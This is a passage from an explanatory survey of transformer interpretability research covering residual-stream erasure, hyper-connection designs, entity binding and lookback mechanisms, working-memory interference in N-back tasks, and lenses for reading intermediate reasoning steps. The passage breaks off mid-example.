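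To erase a feature, a component must subtract the amount present in the stream, so it first has to read that amount. A neuron can do this if its write direction is the opposite of its read direction. For example, if r is the feature's direction, with length 1, and the stream contains 3r, the neuron reads 3 and adds −3r. An attention head can do the same if it attends to its own position and its output-value circuit turns r into −r.

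Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads may manage memory by clearing dimensions that other layers had filled. Some neurons had nearly opposite read and write directions, and some heads attended mainly to the current token and wrote back the negative of much of what they read. They also warned that some of these components might delete information only in certain contexts, which would be part of the computation rather than general memory management.

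Researchers later found a clear case of erasure in gelu-4l, a four-layer model. Using 300 texts from the model's training data, they tracked how much of the output of one head, L0H2, remained in the stream at each later point. The fraction was about 1 once the head had written, stayed there through the next layer, and fell close to 0 after the attention part of layer 2. Six heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 90% of what L0H2 had written.

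To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output from the input to the layer-2 heads' values and left everything else alone, and most of the erasing stopped. They didn't test whether later components then use the cleared direction for something else, so it's unclear whether the erasing serves to make room.

### When direct logit attribution misleads

Deletion causes problems for direct logit attribution, a popular way of explaining predictions. This method credits each component with its direct contribution to a token's score, as in the last column of the "mat" table.

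In the same example, the word "of" had the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0, −1). The embedding of "the" gets a credit of +1 for "of", and the second MLP gets −1 for erasing the entry responsible for that credit. All the credits still add up to the correct score. Someone who looked only at the embedding would conclude that it pushes the model towards "of", even though nothing it wrote is left in the final stream.

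The same thing happened in gelu-4l. After "I went to university at Michigan", the model's top prediction is "State", and direct logit attribution gives L0H2 substantial credit for preferring it to "University". The researchers then replaced the head's input with unrelated text. The credit barely changed, so it can't have reflected information from the sentence. Doing the same to the other heads with high credit changed their credit a lot.

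They also compared L0H2 with the six erasing heads at about 30,000 positions. Credits for the part of the six heads' output that depended on L0H2 had a correlation of −0.72 with L0H2's own credits. For the heads' whole output, the correlation was only −0.16, probably because these heads have other functions too. This result covers one head in one small model. The researchers picked that head because its output was so consistently erased, and they chose prompts that would make the method fail. Still, the result is a good reason to check an early component's credit with an ablation or a patch before relying on it.

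### Following features through GPT-2 small

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* examines how the model writes and erases individual features. At each layer, it uses a sparse autoencoder, which is a small network trained to rewrite the stream as a sum of a few features from a long list. The author removed each feature in turn, recorded which features changed at the next layer, and kept only the strongest effects. These effects form chains that show a feature being carried from layer to layer.

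For the prompt "Copyright (C", GPT-2 small gives the closing bracket a probability of 82%. At the last token, the author found chains of features for being inside brackets, for words that begin with C, and for acronyms. None of the chains started at the embedding, so the author suspected that attention had written these features. One of the chains for C-words strongly pushed up two features in the last layer, while the acronym chain strongly pushed them down.

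The author tested the chains on new prompts. In a sentence about the programming language Lisp, removing the bracket chain reduced the probability of a plain closing bracket from 42% to almost zero, while removing a control chain of the same size lowered it by only 3 percentage points. In "Foreign Direct Investment (F", removing the acronym chain reduced the probability of "DI" from 99.9% to about 19%, while removing the control lowered it by 1.5 points. The evidence for the C-word chains is much weaker, because removing either them or the control chains eliminated the top prediction, "NET".

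The author reports two further checks that went badly. Keeping only the features in the chains ruined the output, so the chains are far from a complete account of the prediction. Removing those features on random text, where they should be irrelevant, still changed the output, seemingly at random. Superposition would produce this effect, since a reading along one direction always picks up a little of the others, but errors in the autoencoders could also produce it. The author describes the stream as the working memory of a forward pass and says one can see where a hypothesis about the next token appears and where a layer erases it. But the method drops weak effects, so a chain may end because its effect faded below the cut-off, even if no layer erased it.

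### A stream that grows with depth

Information can also lose influence without being deleted. Normalisation rescales only the copy each layer reads, so the stream vector itself tends to grow in magnitude with depth, and each layer's share of it shrinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this growth and notes that the team behind the Kimi models calls the shrinking share "dilution".

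If every addition has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, the stream has length √100 = 10 after 100 additions. Normalisation divides everything by that length, so the first addition, which initially made up the whole stream, now appears at a tenth of its original size. If the additions all pointed the same way, the stream would have length 100 and the first addition would appear at a hundredth of its size. A late layer therefore has to add a longer vector to have the same effect as an early one, which makes the stream even longer.

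By the rule above, the noise in a reading also grows with the stream's length. A feature of strength 1 that was easy to read in layer 5 may be hard to read in layer 50, even though nothing has changed it. Erasing old features would therefore help even if no other component reused their directions, because it keeps the stream shorter.

### Widening the stream

If the stream is too narrow, widening it while leaving the layers as they are should improve the model. Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, do this with several parallel streams per position, usually four. DeepSeek's V4 models, described above, use a version of them. The model computes three sets of weights from the current contents of the streams. Read weights combine the streams into one input of the ordinary width, write weights set how much of a layer's output goes to each stream, and mixing weights blend the streams with one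 another. With a single stream and all weights set to 1, this is the ordinary update rule. Hyper-connections add very little arithmetic, whereas making the whole model four times as wide would make its weight matrices about 16 times as large.

The weakness of hyper-connections is that the effects of mixing multiply from layer to layer. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that mixing could amplify the signal up to about 3,000-fold in a model with 27 billion parameters, and the model's training loss suddenly rose around step 12,000. Their version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the mixing weights to be nonnegative and each row and column of the mixing matrix to add up to 1. Mixing then only takes weighted averages of the streams, and the largest amplification drops to about 1.6-fold. V4 uses mHC.

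With four streams, mHC lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.021 compared with an ordinary stream, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token was about 2% higher. Despite this small difference, benchmark scores rose from 46.7% to 53.8% on school maths problems (GSM8K) and from 43.8% to 51.0% on a set of hard reasoning tasks (BBH). Training took 6.7% longer.

Widening the stream further brings smaller gains. In *Virtual Width Networks*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used a related design to make the stream two, four and eight times as wide in a model that uses 0.8 billion parameters per token. The loss fell by 0.020, 0.028 and 0.035, so the first doubling helped more than the next two together. A larger model with a stream eight times as wide reached the ordinary model's loss with 2.5 times fewer training tokens. They consider widths of 1.5 to 4 times the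 usual more practical on current hardware, because moving very wide vectors in and out of memory takes time even when there is little arithmetic to do.

mHC levels off in a similar way. *xHC* (2026) reports that going from 4 to 16 streams reduced the loss of a 2.5-billion-parameter model by only 0.006 and required 32% more computation. It suggests a reason: each layer still produces only one output vector, so extra streams can only hold different weighted sums of the same outputs. In gpt-oss-120b, for instance, each position receives an embedding and 72 additions. A model of that depth would have nothing new to put in a 74th stream.

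Using four streams now adds less training time. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, removed the mixing and let groups of four successive attention and MLP parts compute their weights from the same state. At the largest width they timed, 6,144, this reduced the extra training time from 7.0% with mHC to 2.4%. Their 30-billion-parameter model matched mHC's loss of 1.561 and averaged 63.1 over 14 benchmarks, compared with a loss of 1.579 and an average of 59.3 for an ordinary stream.

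### What the gains prove

These results show that a single stream with plain addition isn't the best way to pass information between layers, but not that the ordinary stream is full. The new designs add room and also let each layer read a different amount of each earlier output. Either change could explain the gain, and so could easier training.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the ingredients. They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with four streams and fixed some of the weights:

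| What the model could adjust | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one ordinary stream) | 1.678 |
| Constrained mixing only | 1.678 |
| Read weights only | 1.678 |
| Write weights only | 1.676 |
| Read and write weights | 1.660 |
| Unconstrained mixing only | 1.660 |
| Read and write weights, constrained mixing (mHC) | 1.659 |
| Read and write weights, unconstrained mixing | 1.657 |

Four streams add nothing if they stay identical. They normally start as identical copies of the embedding, and they remain identical if every layer writes the same output to all of them and mixing only takes weighted averages. The versions with only constrained mixing or only read weights are therefore ordinary transformers that store everything four times. Adjusting only the write weights does little more than scale each layer's output. The loss drops by about 0.02 once the streams can differ in a way that later layers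 can use. The experiment shows that extra room doesn't help unless the model can use it, but not whether the benefit comes from the room itself or from the choice of how to use it.

Other designs suggest that the choice matters a lot. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, trained two versions of attention residuals at 400 million parameters. The full version keeps every earlier output separate, while the block version keeps only the sum of the outputs from each group of layers. Perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) was 12.73 with an ordinary stream, 12.35 with the full version and 12.12 with the block version. The full version stores more but did worse than the block version, so storage does not seem to be all that matters.

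They also added a separate memory alongside the ordinary stream. Each layer stores its output under a short vector, called a key, and later layers retrieve a blend of the outputs whose keys match their query. Keys that aren't perpendicular cause the same interference as features in superposition, so before each write the model subtracts what the memory already returns for that key from the new output and stores only the difference. This reduced perplexity to 12.08. A smaller memory, with as many numbers as mHC's four streams, still reached 12.14, against 12.23 for mHC, although that model also had an ordinary stream. In shorter training runs, layers that could read only from the new memory did worse than an ordinary transformer, so the memory doesn't replace everything that plain addition does.

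Some of the gains credited to width have other sources. The full xHC design uses 16 streams and clearly beats mHC, but it also adds information from neighbouring tokens to what the MLP layers write. In a 10-billion-parameter model, going from 4 to 16 streams with mHC lowered the loss from 2.004 to 1.998, and adding the information from neighbouring tokens lowered it further to 1.984. This addition helped more when there were more streams, so the extra streams did have some value.

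Models don't always use all the room they have, either. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) examined small models with four streams and found that the layers read mostly from one stream and wrote mostly to it. That stream's vector also grew much longer than the others in the deeper layers, and the stream held most of the features they could identify. These last two findings matter because heavy reading alone would be weak evidence that the model depends on the stream. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports that in block attention residuals, how much the layers read from a source is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

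Removing streams gives a more direct test. *Ablate and Rescue* set two of the four streams to zero in an mHC model with 781 million parameters, then restored one of them. Restoring one stream undid 58% to 84% of the damage to the predictions on average, depending on the pair. The streams therefore held much of the same information, which one wouldn't expect in a model that was very short of space.

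The overlap may partly be a failure of training. Alimaskina and colleagues suspected that one stream takes over because all four start identical, so they let the model learn slightly different scales for the copies of the embedding. The streams became more even in length, and perplexity on held-out text fell by 0.2 to 1.8 in all four models they tested.

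## How does attention find the right stored item, and why does it sometimes use the wrong one?

Information in the stream is only useful if a later position can pick out the item it needs. Suppose that in a story Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. A model that has stored only "Bob", "Carla", "beer" and "coffee" can't work out who has the beer, because a story with the drinks swapped contains the same four items. The model also has to store which items belong together, which researchers call the binding problem.

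The story is new to the model, so the weights can't hold the answer. The links between the items must be in the vectors the model computes as it processes the text.

### Labels for things that belong together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found an early answer. They gave the model LLaMA-30B passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked for each person's city. They suspected that the model marks each pair by adding a label to the vectors of its members:

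vector at "France" = France + label 1

vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + label 2

Each name would get a label matching its country's, and the model would answer a question about Bob by finding the country whose label goes with his.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the vectors at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand", which should swap the labels without changing the countries. The model's accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they also swapped the labels of the names, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

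The labels can also fail. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt moved the labels of two pairs close together, and accuracy dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing. They also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so these labels are common but not universal.

### The lookback mechanism, step by step

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how attention uses such labels. They studied stories like the one about Bob and Carla, followed by a question such as "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" In what they call a lookback, the model copies a label to two positions, and attention later matches the copies to retrieve the information stored beside one of them.

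In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it works like this:

1. The model labels each person, object and drink by its order of appearance. "Bob" becomes the first person, "bottle" the first object and "beer" the first drink. The labels for people and objects are at their own words in layers 20–34.
2. Attention copies the labels of Bob and the bottle to the position of "beer", where they serve as an address. In layers 33–38, the stream there holds this address together with the label "first drink".
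3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, attention copies their labels to the last position of the prompt, a colon. This copy is the pointer, and it is in place by layer 34.
4. Attention at the colon matches the pointer to the address at "beer" and copies the label "first drink" from there. The colon's stream holds that label in layers 34–52.
5. "First drink" now serves as a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56, attention matches it to the same label at "beer" and copies the word "beer", which becomes the answer.

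The match in step 4 is a dot product of a query and a key, as in any attention head. Suppose that four entries of the stream stand for first person, second person, first object and second object, and that the head compares them directly:

| Position | Address | Match with "Bob, bottle" (1, 0, 1, 0) | Match with "Bob, cup" (1, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| beer | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| coffee | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

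"Beer" is clearly the best match for Bob and the bottle, but both drinks match Bob and the cup halfway. The right answer for the cup is "unknown", because Bob didn't see what Carla poured, so the model needs to do more than pick the best match.

An induction head also matches something at the current position with something stored earlier, but its query comes from the current token's identity. In a lookback, both sides of the match are copies of a label that the model wrote elsewhere. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model works this way because it processes the story before the question arrives. It can't prepare the answer in advance, but it can store each drink with an address that will work for whatever question follows.

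### Testing the steps by patching

In the most convincing test, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on two stories. In the original story, the answer to the question is the second drink, coffee. The second story introduces the same people and objects in the opposite order, with new drinks, so the answer to the same question is the first drink, tea. They copied the vector at the colon from the second story's run into the original run, one layer at a time.

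After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the copied vector already held the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both questions. This makes sense if the copied vector held only the label "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. A vector that held the word "tea", or nothing relevant, wouldn't have produced "beer".

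They also replaced the vectors at the names of the people and objects with ones that had the opposite order labels. This changed the answer only when they kept the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the address and the pointer both changed, so they still matched.

The labels take up only a small part of the stream. For Llama-3-70B, the researchers searched for the fewest directions that would carry each effect, and patching only these directions worked about as well as patching the whole vector. They also found the mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but patched only whole vectors in those models. For all three models, they used stories for which the model gave the correct answer, so the experiments explain correct answers better than mistakes.

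The model uses another lookback when the story includes a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions. It seems to write a label for this fact at that sentence and copy it to the later tokens. Patching the sentence changed the answer in layers 10–23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In between, the answer changed only when both were patched, presumably because patching only one leaves the address and pointer mismatched. This lookback may retrieve the order label of the person being watched, but that is less certain.

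Researchers have also found some evidence of the mechanism beyond these stories. Qwen2.5-14B used the same steps with three people, three objects and three drinks, at least when nobody could observe anyone else. On BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B showed similar steps in similar layers, but it stored the labels along different directions. Directions found in one set of stories therefore won't necessarily work for reading the labels in other texts.

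### Following a chain of variables

Some questions require several lookups in a row. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer, with 12 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, on 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the model had to give the value of the variable named on the last line. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8, and finding it takes three steps. Some programs required following a chain of four steps while ignoring irrelevant chains.

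The model first learned only to answer with a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Then it mostly picked the digit on the first or second line, which was right 56% of the time because long chains often start there. Much later in training it learned to follow the chains, and accuracy rose above 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit and patched vectors from that run into the original run. In general, the digit moved along the chain, from the position of "8" to the "b" in q = b, and then to the "q" in z = q. Attention only carries information forward in the text, so the model had worked out these values before it reached the question. With the lookbacks in the Bob and Carla stories, the model does more of the work after it reaches the question.

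Head 5 in layer 6 did most of the first step, and heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 did the second and third. This fits the rule that each hop needs its own layer. One head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model represents variables in much the same way at each step.

The model also stored variable names and their values separately in the stream. The researchers found 10 directions for digits and 26 for variable names. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the stream as an addressable memory, like a computer's, in which a name can be used to look up a value.

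However, the model still often used the old shortcut when the answer was on the first line, copying the digit straight to the end in an early layer without following the chain. Even a model trained only on such programs can therefore use different methods to solve two that look equally hard.

### Where along the text the information is parked

In the Bob and Carla story, the address is at "beer" because this is the first position that can contain information about the person, the object and the drink. By the same logic, a full stop would be a good place to summarise a sentence, since it comes after everything else and has little meaning of its own.

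Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B. They fine-tuned the models on short logic puzzles, such as whether Harry is round if he is tall and tall people are round. At each layer, they set the vectors at full stops and question marks to zero to test whether they were necessary. They also set all the other vectors to zero to test whether the punctuation vectors were enough.

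| Model | Layers where punctuation was both needed and enough |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma-2 2B | None |

In the last five layers of GPT-2, the question mark alone was enough. Full stops mattered more in the early layers, so the model may first collect each sentence's information at its full stop and then gather the relevant information at the question mark.

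The models store the information in different places, so the location clearly isn't a fixed feature of transformers. The reason for the difference is uncertain. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has to compress more because it is small and handles shorter texts. But they also retrained all of GPT-2's weights and made only small low-rank adjustments to the other two models, which could have affected where the information ended up.

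Setting vectors to zero is also a crude test. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark alone was enough when everything else was set to zero. But accuracy was low when the researchers removed the full stops and kept most of the other tokens, including the question mark. They suspect that the other tokens diluted it, which would mean that surrounding tokens can keep a model from using information that is present.

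### Order labels blur in long lists

Twenty order labels are harder to keep apart than two or three. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the models use two kinds of pointer besides order, and they devised a way to tell the three apart.

Take the list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and ask what Tim loves. In another list, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last position from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what the vector points to:

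| What the copied vector points to | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" itself | pie |

With 20 groups of items, Gemma-2 2B relied almost entirely on order for groups near the start and end of the list. For groups in the middle, the order label determined only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the right position, as one would expect if neighbouring labels are hard to tell apart. The other two pointers were much more precise.

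Suppose a model reads "Tim loves tea" and is then asked "Who loves tea?" Searching for "tea" in the stream at "Tim" would find nothing, because "Tim" comes before "tea" and the stream there can't contain any information about it. The model therefore needs a direct pointer to the answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a formula that adds up the three pointers, with a wide peak for order and narrow peaks for the other two. Its predictions scored 0.95 against the model's output, where 1 is perfect agreement. A formula with only a precise order pointer scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all the items as equally likely.

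The patched vector makes the pointers lead to different items, but in a normal prompt they all lead to the same one, so a blurred order label doesn't have to cause a mistake. It matters more when the other pointers weaken. When the researchers put 10,000 tokens of filler between the items, the pointer based on the queried word lost influence and order became even more blurred in the first half of the list. They suggest this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

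### A memory test in which content misleads

In the N-back task, a psychological test of working memory, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. In the 2-back version, the person must compare the last letter of "r t k r" with "t", so the correct answer is "no match". The "r" three positions back is a lure because it matches the last letter but is in the wrong position. A search by content would find it, and only information about order can rule it out.

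In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and scored them by d′, which is 0 at chance and rises as a model answers "match" more often to real matches than to non-matches. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. A model equally accurate on matches and non-matches would get 90% right at a d′ of 2.57, but only about 60% at 0.52. At N = 2, the models typically answered "match" to 79% of the lures one place away from the target, but to only 4% of other non-matches.

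People also get worse as N grows and fall for lures, but a transformer's errors are harder to explain because all the letters are still in its text and attention can reach any of them. The likely explanations are that attention is too imprecise to pick out the right position, or that it reaches the right letter but the other letters interfere with the decision.

### Finding the letter and using it

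Gong first looked at misses, where a model answers "no match" to a real match. The five attention heads most important for the task attended more to a neighbouring line than to the target's on only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4 (medians across models). In many of the other misses, the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer, while in the rest it pointed to the right one, but later layers lost it.

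The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is an exception, with heads that were off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. GPT-2 Large was similar, but Gong left it out of the medians because its top heads hardly attended to any of the relevant lines. In these two models, the five chosen heads may not be the ones that find the letter.

In 91–96% of the errors caused by lures, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target's line. This would be expected if attention heads match the current letter wherever it appeared. To avoid the error, the model has to use information about how far back the letter appeared.

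The stream contains this information. Gong trained a probe on the stream at the current letter to tell matches from lures, and scored it by how often it would rank a random match above a random lure:

| | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Best probe | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Even when the model answered a lure incorrectly, the probe classified the lure correctly in 95% of cases at N = 2 and 86% at N = 3. The model had computed where the letter was but made little use of that information.

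### Sharper attention or less interference

Gong then tried to fix both possible problems in the models, at N = 2 to 4. To make attention more precise, Gong concentrated the attention weights of the top three heads. To reduce interference, Gong found the 19 directions that distinguish the task's 20 letters and halved the stream's content along them, at every layer and on every earlier line except the target's.

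| Change | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the competing letters' content | +0.60 |
| Do the same with 19 random directions | −0.03 |
| Remove the target letter's content instead | −1.54 |

Removing the competing letters helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. It mainly reduced false alarms, from a median of 23% to 9%, and hardly affected how many real matches the models detected. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d′ at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38, which is higher than the model's normal score at N = 2.

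Gong explains the difference with a simple formula. If one removes a share α of the competing letters' content, then

d′ = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

S is the gap that the target letter produces between matches and non-matches. β is how much the other letters change this gap, and it is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". σ_D is the spread that the other letters add to the decision, and σ_z is the spread from everything else.

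Suppose S = 2, β = −0.5, σ_D = 1.2 and σ_z = 0.8. With nothing removed, d′ is 1.5/1.44, or 1.04. Removing half of the competing content raises it to 1.75. Sharpening a few heads can only remove the content those heads bring in from the wrong lines. If that is 5% of the competing content, d′ rises to about 1.1, because the rest comes from other heads and layers.

These results suggest that the models are limited by how they use the letters rather than by how well they find them. Attention was on the right letter in most misses, making it more precise hardly helped, and the information needed to reject lures was already in the stream. The probe is stronger evidence for this than the removal experiment, because it reads the stream of an unchanged model. Attention computes its keys from the same vectors that Gong changed in the removal experiment, so blurring a lure's letter also makes the heads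 less likely to attend to it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from finding the right letter more often.

The removal also isn't a practical way to improve models, because it requires knowing which line is the target so that line can be spared. A model that could reliably pick out that line when making its decision would have little need for the removal. When Gong tried an earlier method that removes a single letter direction at the answer positions, the median gain was only 0.11.

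### Larger models and people

The transformer design doesn't impose this limit. Gong trained tiny transformers on the task from scratch. With a single attention layer and no residual stream, d′ fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. With two layers, a residual stream and learned position codes, d′ was between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. The first layer can copy the letter from N positions earlier into the current position's residual stream, and the second can compare the two letters there. The pretrained models have at least six layers, which is enough for this solution, but they were trained on ordinary text and apparently didn't learn it reliably.

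Increasing model size alone doesn't remove the interference either, and the benefit of removing competing letters tended to grow with size. Replacing the output of the ten most important heads with its average lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. Gong concludes that larger models spread the task over more heads, but some of this difference would be expected anyway because ten heads are a smaller share of a large model.

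Gong tested models that are small by today's standards on an artificial task, using sequences of letters. But *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports a similar weakness in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. Their retrieval accuracy kept falling as interference increased, with no sign of levelling off, regardless of the total length of the text.

Both papers compare this with human working memory. Some psychologists explain lure errors in people the same way, saying that the items are still available but compete when the person has to use one. Gong didn't test people, so the comparison rests on earlier studies and on the similar pattern of errors. This explanation is also harder to check in people, because a wrong answer looks the same whether someone recalled the wrong letter or misjudged the right one. Researchers can examine these two steps separately in a model.

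## Can the steps of unspoken reasoning be seen in the stream?

The stories and puzzles above contain the facts needed to answer them, but other questions require a model to combine facts from its weights. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". This is a multi-hop question because the answer depends on an unstated intermediate fact, that the animal is a spider. But the model could instead have learned a direct association between webs, legs and the number eight.

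Finding "spider" in the stream wouldn't show that the model uses it to reach the answer. If the model does, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. This replacement should also work in earlier layers than directly replacing 8 with 6. Otherwise, "spider" might just be part of how the model represents 8.

### Evidence from earlier models

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they found that about 70% of the time the stream pointed more strongly to the singer, Stevie Wonder in this example, than it did when the prompt named a different song. For the second hop, they pushed the stream further towards the singer. In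 60% of cases, this moved the model's predictions closer to those for the prompt that named him directly, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

Both effects occurred together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Results varied widely by question type, with up to 23% of types showing the two-hop pattern in more than 80% of cases.

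Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked at where each hop happens, using questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They left out questions that a model could answer from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", because those don't require both hops. They then inserted vectors from the stream into a different prompt, which led the model to describe what each vector represented. Vectors taken at "Imagine" and its equivalents in other questions produced the intermediate answer, in this example John Lennon, in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared around layer 8 on average when the model answered correctly. The final answer, in this example Yoko Ono, first appeared at the last word around layer 17.

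The models sometimes failed even though they could answer each half of the question separately. In these cases, Biran and colleagues copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue, so that it ran some of its layers twice. For 32–66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers led to the right answer. They concluded that the first hop sometimes finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. However, a 40-layer model has 780 possible pairs of layers, so some of the successes may be luck.

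A year later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features led to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, it answered "Sacramento".

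They also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so a model can use both to answer the same question. The method is laborious and gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues used a cheaper kind of tool, called a lens, which turns the stream at any layer into a ranked list of words. The simplest is the logit lens, from 2020, which applies the model's final step directly to a middle layer:

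logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the stream at that layer, norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The logit lens works well in late layers but often produces meaningless fragments in earlier ones, which represent words along different directions from late layers.

The tuned lens, from 2023, first applies a linear map to the vector and adds a constant. Researchers train a separate map and constant for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

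The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also translates the vector, but it uses derivatives instead of training. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, each entry gives how much one number in the final stream would change if one number in the stream at layer ℓ changed slightly. A change at position t can affect the final stream there and, through attention, at later positions t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables:

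J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all positions t, all t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

The prompts were 128 tokens long and similar to the text used in pretraining. The average is a single table of d × d numbers for each layer, where d is the width of the stream. The readout is then

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Each word has its own row in the product W_U J_ℓ, called its J-lens vector. This vector is the direction in the stream that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to output the word now or later.

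The three lenses gave quite different results in Sonnet 4.5 on a question whose intermediate step is Mars and whose answer is "red". Layer numbers for Claude models are percentages of the model's depth.

| Lens | Top words, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
| J-lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

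The J-lens also helps in much smaller models. *J-Space* (2026), an online explainer, applies the logit lens and the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word in layers 22–24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

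Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens found the steps most reliably in all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions. The tuned lens came last. However, the tuned lens was best and the J-lens worst at predicting the model's next word through most of the layers, so the lens that best predicts the final answer isn't necessarily the best at finding the steps before it.

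Even the J-lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Barez and colleagues put its most informative range in Sonnet 4.5 at about 38–92% of the model's depth. Early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain something that the lens fails to read. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found some support for the second explanation in Qwen3-8B, where the approximations behind the lens became less accurate further from the output.

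### Why a fitted map skips ahead

A fitted map learns to use anything in the stream that helps predict the final output. If "spider" and a question about legs usually lead to "eight", the map can output "eight" before the model has computed it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, explains why a derivative behaves differently. The derivative measures the effect of making "spider" very slightly stronger, which is too small a change to set off further computation.

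Suppose the stream has a "spider" entry that is always 0 or 1 and that later layers leave unchanged. One later layer also writes 1 into an "eight" entry whenever the spider entry is above 0.5. When the spider entry is 1, the two methods give:
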